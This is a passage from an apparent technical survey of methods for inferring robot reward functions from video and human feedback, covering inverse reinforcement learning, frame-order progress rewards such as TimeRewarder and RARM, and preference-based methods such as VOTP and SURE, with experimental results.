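Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that any reward fits any behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

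That planner is absurd, and the obvious reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They then show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take, and greedily collects it.
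- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action they in fact take, and always picks the worst option.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain. They argue that a sensible explanation must also specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what a person will pay, and why this effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is informal, and they label it a conjecture.

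The negation problem is harder to escape. If the sensible explanation's reward is negated and its planner is replaced with one that tries to minimise reward, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is identical, and the description is only slightly longer. Under the reversed explanation, people who open drawers want them shut but act against that goal. Observing more environments doesn't help, since the reversed reward and planner predict the same behaviour as the originals in all of them. Choosing the wrong reward can also lead to large losses. The paper cites a result that, whatever an agent ignorant of the reward does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

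Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody believes the reversed explanation, and that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. They conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, such as that people mostly get what they are trying to get. They call these normative assumptions and want researchers to find a minimal set of them. One intermediate approach they mention starts from noisy rationality and lets the data adjust the planner.

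Several of the video methods already make a similar assumption. VIP takes the last frame of a clip as the goal, so it treats the outcome as intended. If a clip ends with a mug broken by accident, VIP still learns to reach that outcome.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

In practice, researchers choose a planner in advance, usually noisy rationality, and then add assumptions about the reward. This can work well. Rawat and Rust describe work by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who inferred what travellers value from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. But road travel is a favourable case, because the map lists every available turn and where it leads, and the destination is known for most trips.

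A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out a preference for a particular action, such as pressing the left button. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Fu and colleagues (2018) that a method based on this assumption finds the true reward up to a constant if the assumption holds and the world is deterministic. Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot learned to crawl using the recovered reward, whereas a policy learned by a rival method that imitates the demonstrations failed completely.

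Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state. A study of serial fiction readers, for example, sets the reward for quitting to 0 and infers the other rewards from how often people keep reading. Setting a cook's reward for standing still to 0 would be wrong when the cook is tired and enjoys standing still. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong choice goes unnoticed, because the model fits the observed behaviour just as well.

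*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the average (centroid) of the rewards that fit the observed behavior. In the three-state world, the average of all rewards between −1 and 1 that make L at least as good as R is ⅓ at L and −⅓ at R. The average reward at an exit that nobody has seen the agent use is 0, so the agent would rank that exit between L and R. This is a sensible compromise when nothing else is known, but it adds no information about the agent.

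*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) recovers rewards that change over time, assuming that changes are rare. Its algorithm starts at the end of the recorded period and extends a single reward backwards for as long as that reward can explain the behaviour. It then marks a switch and starts on a new reward. This provably finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches. Unlike PRISM, the algorithm doesn't need the number of rewards in advance.

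The algorithm needs an enormous amount of data. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five switches, it found all five when given the exact action probabilities or when estimating them from 8 million recordings. With a million recordings it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only about one. Small errors in the estimated probabilities make it hard to distinguish a real switch from noise, and halving the errors takes four times as much data. When the algorithm got the number of switches wrong, it always reported too few, which is at least safer than reporting too many.

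Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the changing reward is a mixture of a few fixed features, such as being at home or at the water, without specifying the features. They learned the reward from exact action probabilities on an open grid, then used it to plan on two altered grids. The table shows how well each resulting policy predicted an agent with the true reward. Numbers closer to 0 are better.

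| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best for their recovered reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy method with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Their reward came close to the true one on both grids. The two older methods were worse than the unchanged policy on the grid with barriers, and one of them was worse on both. Generalising is the main reason to recover a reward at all, and here a poorly chosen reward generalised worse than plain copying. (The dynamic method received fewer demonstrations, because it couldn't handle as many.)

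### Tasks with stages, and asking for more

A pot of soup looks the same before and after a cook salts it, but the cook reaches for the salt only while the soup is unsalted. Explaining this requires a reward that depends on more than the visible state, such as one defined by a reward machine, a small flow chart whose nodes are the stages of a task. Certain events, like adding salt, move the agent from one node to another and determine the reward.

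Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the flow chart and the events that matter. They use the fact that an agent in the same place sometimes behaves differently depending on where it has been. If a patrolling robot in the corridor turns left after one history and right after another, the two histories must have led to different nodes. The program collects such pairs and searches for flow charts consistent with all of them.

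Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that the search needs only those of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, that comes to 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In the experiment, nine steps were enough to recover the correct machine, apart from the names of its nodes and events. Even nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes.

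The program narrows down the candidate machines faster by choosing which pairs of histories to compare. It starts from short histories, which leave many candidates, and looks for a pair of longer histories where half of the candidates put the agent at the same node after both and half don't. It then checks what the agent does after each history. If the agent behaves differently, the candidates that put it at the same node are wrong. On the patrol task, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct machine with histories of up to 13 steps and about 292,000 pairs. When the pairs were chosen at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

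The method needs more than video alone provides, although the paper's title refers to "raw state trajectories". The histories consist only of states, but the program also needs the effects of the actions and the probability of each action after each history. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that in practice someone would have to estimate these probabilities from recordings that include actions. The questions are a further obstacle, since they are about what the agent would do after a history that the program selects. A robot in a simulator can answer them, but the answers for a cook filmed years ago are available only if the archive happens to contain the right history.

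### When the actions are missing too

Without action labels, the choice probabilities π(a|s) are no longer observable. What remains is how often one state follows another:

P(s′|s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

Someone who knows the effects of every action can sometimes infer which action was taken from what changed. In chess, the positions before and after a move reveal the move, so it doesn't need to be recorded separately. In video, both the actions and their effects are unknown, and different combinations of the two can explain the same footage.

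Suppose that 90% of the recorded steps from S go to L. At least three explanations fit the same frames, and they imply different rewards. If the agent has full control over where it goes, it chose L nine times out of ten, and the reward there is 0.24 higher than at R, as calculated above. If the agent tried to reach L every time and failed in one case out of ten, its preference for L is much stronger, and the data put no upper limit on it. If the agent's choice has no effect and it moves to L by chance 90% of the time, any reward fits, including one that is lower at L than anywhere else.

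The last case fits every video, because one can always suppose that actions change nothing and that the states would have followed each other anyway. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward, this explanation leaves the reward undetermined, and ruling it out also requires an assumption. The ICVF's optimism bias comes from the opposite assumption, that the agent could have chosen every change.

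Substitutes for the missing actions help only partly. RLV's pseudo-labels would describe the person's choices in terms of what a gripper could have done. One could instead group latent actions and use these groups in PRISM in place of its 32 groups of arm movements. But latent actions also encode changes that the person didn't cause. If a drawer sticks by chance, PRISM would treat the sticking as the person's choice and try to infer a reward that explains it.

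## Progress rewards: using frame order without an intention variable

Inverse reinforcement learning struggles with video because it has to explain choices that the camera didn't record. Progress rewards avoid this problem by assuming more about the footage, namely that every clip shows someone competently doing the task. Later frames then show more progress than earlier ones, so a frame's position in its clip can serve as a training label without human annotation. These methods don't infer what the person wanted, because they assume it was to do the task.

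*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and that the value of the state rises along each of them. It argues for the rising value from a true reward that is positive at every step, but such a reward can make the value fall. If each of the last three steps earns 1, without discounting, the value falls from 3 to 2 to 1. A reward of −1 at every step before the goal, as in ViVa, does give rising values, and *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this reward. Without discounting, the value is then exactly minus the number of steps remaining, provided the demonstration takes the shortest route and the world has no randomness.

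### Ranking frames, or placing them on a scale

Rank2Reward gives each frame s a score u(s). For two frames i and j of the same clip, the scores should satisfy

P(i comes after j) = exp u(sᵢ) / ( exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ) )

so a frame that scores 2 points higher comes later with a probability of 88%. Methods that learn from human preferences use the same formula, but here the order of the frames replaces the human judge.

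A score trained only on good clips can be wrong anywhere else. In a test maze, Yang, Tjia and colleagues found high scores in places the demonstrators never went. They therefore train a second network, D(s), to distinguish the demonstrators' frames from the robot's own, and combine the two:

r(s) = log p(s) + α log( D(s) / (1 − D(s)) ), where p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

A real robot arm trained with this reward learned to open a drawer in 6,079 steps and to sweep every object off a table. With a similar method that lacked the ranking, the arm never learned the drawer task and left 60% of the objects on the table. But Rank2Reward needs a new model for each task. The team also trained a version on 20,000 Ego4D clips and plotted its output for four other clips, but didn't use it to train a robot.

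*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicts where a frame lies between a start frame and a goal frame. If the start frame is at position i in the clip, the goal frame at g and the frame between them at j, the label is (j − i)/(g − i), so a frame 30 steps into a 120-step stretch gets 0.25. The network outputs a mean and a spread, and the reward is the mean minus a penalty for a wide spread. Because the goal is an input, one network can serve many tasks.

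PROGRESSOR keeps training its reward while the robot practises. For frames from the robot's own attempts, the new target is 90% of the current estimate, which lowers the reward for states that no expert visited. Once the robot performs well, its frames look like the expert's, and the network receives conflicting targets. In a simulated reaching task, the robot's returns fell as training continued, and Ayalew and colleagues suspect the conflicting targets were the reason.

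### TimeRewarder, one pair of frames at a time

TimeRewarder takes two frames from a clip and predicts how far apart they are in time, as a fraction of the clip's length. For frames u and v of a clip with T frames, the label is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a clip of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 50 is labelled 0.3, and the reverse is labelled −0.3. The backward pairs give the network examples of progress being undone, which successful videos rarely contain.

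The robot will need a reward at every step, so the network has to be accurate for neighbouring frames. Liu and colleagues therefore sample a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. For the 101-frame clip, 19% of the training pairs are neighbours, compared with 2% if every pair were equally likely.

The label for neighbouring frames is only 0.01 in this clip. The network predicts a probability for each of 20 equal bins spanning −1 to 1, rather than predicting the number directly. The training target splits the probability between the two nearest bins so that their weighted average equals the label. If each bin stands for its midpoint, a label of 0.01 becomes 60% on the bin at 0.05 and 40% on the bin at −0.05. One step backwards swaps these percentages, so the network learns the difference between a step forward and a step back as a 20-point shift in probability.

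During practice, the network stays fixed and the robot's reward is

r = F(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α · success

where F is the predicted distance between the current frame and the next, and success is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The team set α to about ten times the largest learned reward in the first hundred or so attempts.

VIP's rewards add up to 0 around a closed loop because each is a difference between two stored values. F isn't computed that way, so its rewards around a loop may not add up to 0. If F's errors were positive all the way round, a robot could collect reward by going in circles, as the simulated bicycle did. Training on backward pairs makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

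### Ten tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. Liu and colleagues chose ten, including opening a drawer, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a basketball in a basket. Scripted controllers produced 100 videos of each task, without action labels. The starting positions varied widely, which made it hard to earn reward just by resembling a particular demonstration. The team then trained the same online learner for 200,000 steps on each method's reward plus the success signal.

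TimeRewarder reached the highest success rate, and learned fastest, on nine of the ten tasks. Its success rate was nearly perfect on nine tasks. The paper gives learning curves rather than a table of final rates, so its lead over VIP, Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR is hard to state precisely. All four used the same pre-trained image network. VIP did better on some tasks with its original network, but still trailed TimeRewarder on all ten.

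TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. That reward is detailed and uses the simulator's exact state, so researchers often treat it as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues believe it gives too little guidance before the gripper touches the object, whereas the videos show the whole approach. The result means only that this hand-written reward works poorly for training over 200,000 steps. It doesn't show that video can replace any engineered reward.

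VIP's loss may have put it at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss has no lower limit. If every correct distance in a clip of N steps is multiplied by c, the loss becomes 1 − cγᴺ. With 50 steps and γ = 0.98, distances ten times too large lower it from 0.64 to −2.6. In practice, they saw VIP's distances converge to roughly the correct ones times a constant, which preserves the order of the frames, although the loss doesn't guarantee this.

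Two failed attempts illustrate how the rewards differ. In one, the arm moved as if opening a window but didn't touch the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward gave this high rewards and PROGRESSOR's reward rose too early, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the arm made contact. In the other, the arm grasped the basketball but never lifted it, and PROGRESSOR's estimate levelled off near its maximum after the grasp. These are single examples, but an ablation supports them. Without the backward pairs, TimeRewarder did much worse on the basketball and kettle tasks, where failed grasps are common.

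The role of the success signal is less clear. Liu and colleagues report strong results with the learned reward alone on a cube-pushing task in another simulator. On the ten Meta-World tasks, they report that there were no successes within 200,000 steps without the signal, but this may refer only to one of the baselines.

They also tested human video on three tasks. Training on either 20 videos of people or a single video of the simulated robot gave low success rates, but combining the two raised success substantially. When 100 robot videos were already available, adding the human videos only made learning slightly faster. So human video helped most when robot video was scarce, much as Ego4D did for ViVa.

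### Wiping a table

Suppose a person wipes a table with eight strokes, and the table looks the same throughout. In a clip of nine frames, numbered 0 to 8, the cloth is on the left in even frames and on the right in odd frames. The pair "left, then right" has a label of 1/8 for frames 0 and 1, but −1/8 for frames 2 and 1. Over all such pairs, the labels average exactly 0. TimeRewarder therefore learns to give zero reward for a stroke in either direction, so a robot gets the same reward for wiping as for holding the cloth still.

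The problem goes away if progress is visible in the frame, for example as a shrinking red stain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and give an example without repetition. A hand reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and withdraws, passing the same point four steps before the end and again one step before the end. The network can't distinguish these two frames, so it estimates 2.5 steps for both.

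One suggestion is to give the network several recent frames instead of one. A short history would show whether the hand is approaching or leaving, but only a history of the whole job could show that six of eight strokes are done. There is some evidence that history helps in general. In *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026), a model's average progress error fell from 59.5 with only the current frame to 36.6 with the video so far. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) allows for several possible stages at once, because even the visible history may fit more than one.

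### Large Reward Models: frame order from 24 sources

Three systems from 2026 use frame order in different ways. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text. They collected recordings from 24 sources: 20 datasets of real robots, two of people handling objects and two from simulators. From each recording they took the written task and 11 evenly spaced frames, labelled from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then trained three separate reward models, one to estimate progress, one to detect whether the task is complete, and one to identify which of two frames is closer to the goal.

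The progress reward worked best. In a simulator, it raised a robot's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while practice with the simulator's own reward reached 60.7%. Using Qwen3-VL's judgement of whether the task was complete as the reward, without extra training, raised success to 57.6%. The progress reward's gain of 3.3 points is weak evidence, because the team trained only once with each reward and repeated tests of a single robot varied by 2 to 3 points.

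The progress estimates were surprisingly inaccurate. They differed from the time labels by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.378 before training. If all 11 labels are equally common, always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of 0.273. The model was better at ordering states than at placing them on the scale. Its ordering agreed with the simulator's for 80% of pairs from the starting robot's attempts, which may be why the reward was still useful.

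On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to decide which of 60 recorded attempts per task the robot should imitate. Successes across four tasks rose from 82 to 157 out of 240. Pulling a tissue from a box accounts for 48 of the 75 extra successes. On the other three tasks, the success rate rose from 43% to 58%. People supplied the written instructions and the demonstrations for the starting policy. The experiment didn't compare using the scores with asking a person which attempts had succeeded.

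### RARM: one video and a confidence test

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compare five-frame clips. The training videos come from two public collections of people, animals, vehicles and outdoor activities, and contain no robot demonstrations. The network learns to match two clips if they come from the same part of a video, but not if they come from different parts or different videos, or if one is played backwards.

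A person specifies a task by supplying one successful video. RARM cuts it into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value according to its position in the video. During practice, RARM finds the clip that best matches the robot's recent frames. If the match is strong enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any reached before, the robot gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

How strong a match must be depends on the clip. RARM first compares the reference video with itself to see how well each clip can match, then requires the robot to come within 0.5 of that score. In one pair of shirt-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence test, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one.

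Folding a shirt with two arms in three stages was also the hardest real task. After 90 practice attempts, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with RARM, compared with 7 when it was rewarded only for success and 9 with *Robometer* (2026). Across all four real tasks, it succeeded in 102 of 120 trials with RARM, 64 with the success-only reward and 54 with *Robometer*. An operator recorded success or failure after every practice attempt, so the reference video isn't the only human input.

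### Rank-Then-Act: sorting shuffled frames

A model that receives frames in order can give later frames higher scores regardless of their content. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis et al., 2026) prevents this by shuffling all the frames after the first and training a vision-language model on expert videos to recover the order. While the agent practises, the model periodically ranks the frames of a recent window, again shuffled. The reward is the Spearman correlation between these ranks and the true order, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. If the model swaps the middle two of four frames, the correlation is 0.8.

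The agent receives no success signal. The table shows success rates on three levels of the puzzle game Catrap and the opening of a Kirby game.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Rank2Reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | not run |
| Reward only for finishing | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

People supplied only the expert videos and a written goal for the agent. What the model learned from the videos is unclear. When it trained on a full playthrough of Catrap, agents succeeded in 47% of attempts on level 4 and 60% on level 6. When it trained on simulated robot arms instead, the figures were 87% and 53%. With only three runs each, the differences may be noise, but the reward seems to measure something more general than progress in Catrap. It may partly reward any picture that keeps changing in a consistent direction.

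Maksyuta and colleagues tested this weakness with expert videos edited to run forwards and backwards repeatedly before reaching the goal. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising through the repetitions, although the agent made no progress. With windows of three to five seconds it levelled off or fell, and with longer windows it stayed near zero. Not rewarding repetition is right when a robot moves back and forth in front of a door without opening it, but it would be wrong for wiping a table, which requires repeated movements.

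### What the missing intention costs

None of these papers compares its method with an ICVF, so the case for an intention variable rests on how the methods work and on indirect evidence.

Models trained on time labels and ICVFs differ most clearly in how they handle failed recordings. If a hand misses the drawer handle and the clip ends there, a model trained on time labels learns to treat a hand beside a closed drawer as the finished task. An ICVF can use the same clip because it treats the last frame as one possible goal among many. ViVa's kitchen recordings contained only failures, but its robot still learned both cabinet tasks.

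Aimless footage is less of a problem for progress methods than one might expect. RARM could train on videos of animals and traffic because it uses frame order only to learn what matches, and gets the task from the reference video. PROGRESSOR picks its start and goal frames at random from ordinary kitchen footage, so it too treats many different frames as goals. When half of the robot demonstrations had failed, PROGRESSOR could still pick out the useful parts, and it did this better than VIP and R3M on all four real tasks, although people had chosen the goals and the demonstrations.

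The usual substitute for real failures is to play successes backwards. *ReWiND* (2025) reverses part of each video, on the same principle as TimeRewarder's backward pairs. This represents a dropped cup reasonably well, but no reversed success shows a hand closing a few centimetres from a handle. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) examined three recent reward models and found that they overrated unsafe behaviour, poor execution and shortcuts. Adding even a modest amount of real failure data helped, but frame order can't provide the labels for such data. *ProgressFlip* (2026) treats a failure as a loss of progress of unknown size, and in *Grana* (2026) people mark the stretches where the robot lost progress.

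Progress labels can conflict when people pursue different goals from the same state. Suppose half the clips show people opening a half-open drawer and half show people closing it. Moving from half-open to open then gets a positive label in some clips and a negative one in others, and the labels cancel out. Giving the model a goal image, a written instruction or a reference video solves this, so a progress model can serve many goals without an intention variable in the ICVF's sense. Unlike an ICVF, it can't predict side effects such as a falling mug, but neither V-PTR nor ViVa used that ability, so its practical value is unknown.

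The intention also helps separate skill from delay. Suppose a person takes 20 steps to reach the handle, stands still for 50 and opens the drawer in 30. TimeRewarder's labels within the pause cancel, so standing still correctly earns no reward. But the pause doubles the length of the clip, which halves the label for every useful step. If the light changes during the pause, that change is also labelled as progress.

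In an ICVF, the 50 steps that stay at the handle don't serve the goal and get a low weight. Let W be the value of starting to pull at once, v the estimate for the hand on the handle, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9. The estimate settles where

0.9 × (W − v) = 0.1 × 50 × (v − 0.99v)

This gives v = 0.95W, so the pause lowers the value by 5%, compared with a third under plain averaging. The calculation assumes that the frames of the pause are identical and that training converges, and nobody has checked it on household video.

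The same weighting causes the ICVF's optimism bias, but progress models have this bias too. A collection of successful clips includes lucky attempts and leaves out unlucky ones, so lucky steps also count as progress.

RARM and Rank-Then-Act go further and largely ignore speed. RARM gives a reward of 1 for any new maximum, however small the advance, so a robot that passes the reference clips one by one collects twice as much as one that skips every other clip. Rank-Then-Act gives a slow, steady approach the same score as a fast one, and a slow agent has more windows in which to collect it. Discounting discourages slow progress in both systems, and RARM's simulations also penalized the robot for every step.

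## How video-trained rewards compare with explicit human feedback

Progress models need no human labels because they use the order of video frames instead, on the assumption that the people filmed did the task well. With explicit feedback, a person compares clips and says which they prefer. For example, they might watch two clips of a robot opening a drawer, in one of which it knocks a mug off the worktop. This takes the person's time, but their choice can reflect an objection to breaking the mug, which frame order can't capture.

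### Fitting a reward to choices

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a reward model on such choices. The model gives every step of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total R for the clip. The method then assumes that a person chooses clip A over clip B with probability

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rank2Reward applies to pairs of frames.

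Suppose the mug stays intact in clip A but not in clip B, and the untrained model gives A a total reward of 2.0 and B a total of 3.0. It predicts a 27% chance that the person picks A. If the person does pick A, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B. Once the totals are 3.0 and 2.0, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Many different reward changes could produce these totals from a single choice. For example, the model could give higher rewards for the brighter light in clip A. Ruling that out requires more choices between clips with other lighting.

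Only the difference between the clips' total rewards matters. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change that difference if the clips have the same length. If one clip is longer, its total rises more, and the model may learn that long clips are good. *Robometer* cuts every clip to eight frames for this reason.

Comparisons can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. An agent in the three-state world that always goes to L may like L or dislike R. Asking for a choice between a clip that ends at R and one that ends at a neutral exit would distinguish the two.

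It is less clear that people judge clips by adding up rewards. Suppose the true reward is 1 when a drawer is open and 0 before that, and the drawer stays closed in two clips. In one clip the hand reaches the handle, and in the other it moves away. Both totals are 0, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but almost anyone would pick the first. A model trained on that choice learns a kind of progress reward for having a hand on the handle. This may speed up learning, but like ViVa, it risks rewarding a robot for waiting near the goal.

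### How many choices a task takes

Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their raters compared short segments of behaviour and didn't need to understand the algorithm. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the method needed feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. To save effort, the method trained several reward models and asked raters about the segments on which the models' predictions differed most. Even at 1%, an agent that practises for 500,000 steps would need feedback on 5,000 of them, which is still a lot for a person to provide.

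In later studies, the number of human choices varies with the task. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier studies used up to 500 choices for D4RL, a benchmark with simulated hopping and walking robots, and typically up to 10,000 for Meta-World. In their own tests, a standard method needed 50 to 100 choices on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-World to do as well as it did with the true reward.

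Collecting human choices on hardware is slow. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. At that pace, 10,000 rankings would take about 50 days.

### Ten choices for fifty thousand pairs

Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, aims to learn from only ten labelled pairs of clips per task, where each label records which clip is preferred. It extends these preferences to 10,000 unlabelled pairs in D4RL, or 50,000 in Meta-World, by matching videos. S3D, an existing network trained on videos of everyday human activities, turns each clip into an embedding.

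The matching uses optimal transport, which works like planning shipments. Each labelled clip sends an equal share of the total, and each unlabelled clip receives an equal share. A solver looks for a plan that keeps the total shipping distance low, measured between the clips' embeddings, with a small adjustment that encourages each clip to spread its share over several matches.

Take one labelled pair, in which a person preferred a careful clip to a clumsy one, and two unlabelled clips, X and Y. Each labelled clip sends out 0.5. Suppose the plan is as follows:

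| From | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| Careful clip | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clumsy clip | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that X resembles the careful clip and Y the clumsy one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15, which is divided by the largest possible difference, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, to give X a score of 0.6 over Y. With ten labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the differences before scaling them. If the score is above a threshold, VOTP records X as the preferred clip. Otherwise, it drops the pair. The reward model then trains on the real and inferred choices together, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

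The same standard offline learner then trained a policy on each reward in the table below. The Meta-World columns give success rates in per cent.

| Source of the reward | D4RL score | Meta-World, four tasks | Meta-World, drawer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten choices | 65.3 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Ten choices, arranged in a ranked list (LiRE) | 83.2 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Ten choices, spread by VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
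| A correct choice for every pair | 92.4 | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| The task's own reward | 93.6 | 71.0 | 83.2 |

(The paper prints 80.1 where the table has 73.1, but its four task scores average 73.1.)

Spreading the choices more than doubled success on Meta-World. VOTP's lead over LiRE there is less reliable because it comes entirely from the plate-sliding task, where VOTP succeeded in 57.6% of attempts and LiRE in 38.0%. LiRE did better at sweeping an object into a hole, and the two performed almost equally on the door and drawer tasks.

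A script made nearly all of these "choices" by comparing the clips' true rewards. Scripted choices didn't work for one hopping task, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used people's choices for that task. VOTP scored 91.1 with ten of them, compared with 36.5 for the ten choices alone. Perhaps people consider where a hop is heading, which a sum of rewards leaves out, but the experiment doesn't test this.

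In a small test on a real robot arm, operators recorded 50 attempts at each of two tasks, half of them successful. A person then compared five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Across both tasks, VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for training on the same human choices without VOTP and 6 for plain imitation. With so few trials, the difference between 15 and 10 could be due to chance.

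VOTP can only pass on preferences that depend on distinctions S3D makes. Replacing S3D with an image encoder such as R3M generally gave worse results, especially for walking and opening a door, presumably because the choices depended on motion. But if the embedding mostly reflects how the arm moves, a clip with a broken mug in the corner will match one with an intact mug, and VOTP will pass on the wrong preference. Luu and colleagues found that changing the lighting, textures and background had little effect on success, which shows that S3D ignores such details, an advantage only when people's preferences don't depend on them.

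### Which states deserve a label

Ten pairs chosen at random may not be the most useful ten. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked which states in a recording a person should score if there is time for only a few. They searched small simulated worlds for the sets of labels that led to the best policies. The useful labels were on states along the best route and on states from which an agent could return to it after a mistake. Videos of people succeeding at a task show many states along the best route but few of these recovery states.

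Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, turn this into a rule called SURE. A program fits a reward model to the labels so far, trains a policy on the predicted rewards, and asks next about the recorded step with the highest value of

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

Here σ measures the model's uncertainty about the step's reward. The factor ρ is larger for steps from which the current policy can reach states with high estimated value, and it also gives some weight to steps that are common in the data.

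In a kitchen, a gripper in an empty corner might have ρ = 0.01 and σ² = 0.9, giving a score of 0.005. A gripper on the handle might have ρ = 0.05, but many nearby labels reduce σ² to 0.05, so the score is only 0.002. A gripper just short of the handle, with ρ = 0.04 and σ² = 0.5, has the highest score, 0.013, so the program requests a label for that position.

In a large simulated maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of the states to reach 95% of the return that full labelling gave. The best alternative rule for choosing states needed 0.64%, and choosing them at random needed 2.88%. For a simulated running robot, SURE needed 0.71% and the best alternative needed 2.49%. Labelling only uncertain states worked badly in the maze, and labelling only states on promising routes worked badly for the robot.

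These percentages still amount to many labels. The maze dataset has four million steps, so 0.15% is about 6,000 labels, and the runner needed about 1,400. Each label is also an exact number from the simulator, and people find it harder to give exact numbers than to choose between two clips. SURE retrains the policy after every answer, so a person would spend much of the session waiting for the next question.

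### Robot reward models with some human judgement in them

Several groups now train one large reward model for many tasks, so that a new task needs only a written instruction. Although these models are all called "reward models", they differ in how much of their training signal comes from people.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to rate a video of a robot's finished attempt from 1 to 5. Some of the 45,072 training examples have progress scores from people who had evaluated robots in the RoboArena project. The rest started as successful demonstrations from a large public collection, each automatically scored 5. A model can't learn to recognise failure from successes alone, so Lee and colleagues created failed examples from these demonstrations, either by cutting the video off early or by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example,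 a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. Other models checked the resulting scores, and people checked every example in the test set.

The next table gives the average error of the smaller model, in points on the five-point scale.

| Training | All test sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Human scores and successful demonstrations | 1.45 | 0.80 |
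| The same, plus manufactured failures | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training on human scores improved the model's ratings for the type of robot that people had scored. On the whole test set, training without the artificial failures made the model worse than no training at all, probably because it learned to give a 5 to anything from the other robots. The human scores didn't carry over to those robots, and much of the benefit came from the cheap artificial failures.

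*Robometer* uses even less human judgement. It trains on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, mainly to predict progress from frame order, as in the previous section, and to predict which of two clips better fits an instruction. The better clip is labelled as the demonstration rather than a failed attempt at the same task, the clip of the right task rather than another task, or the clip played forwards rather than one that partly runs backwards. All the labels are automatic, apart from progress scores that came with some recordings.

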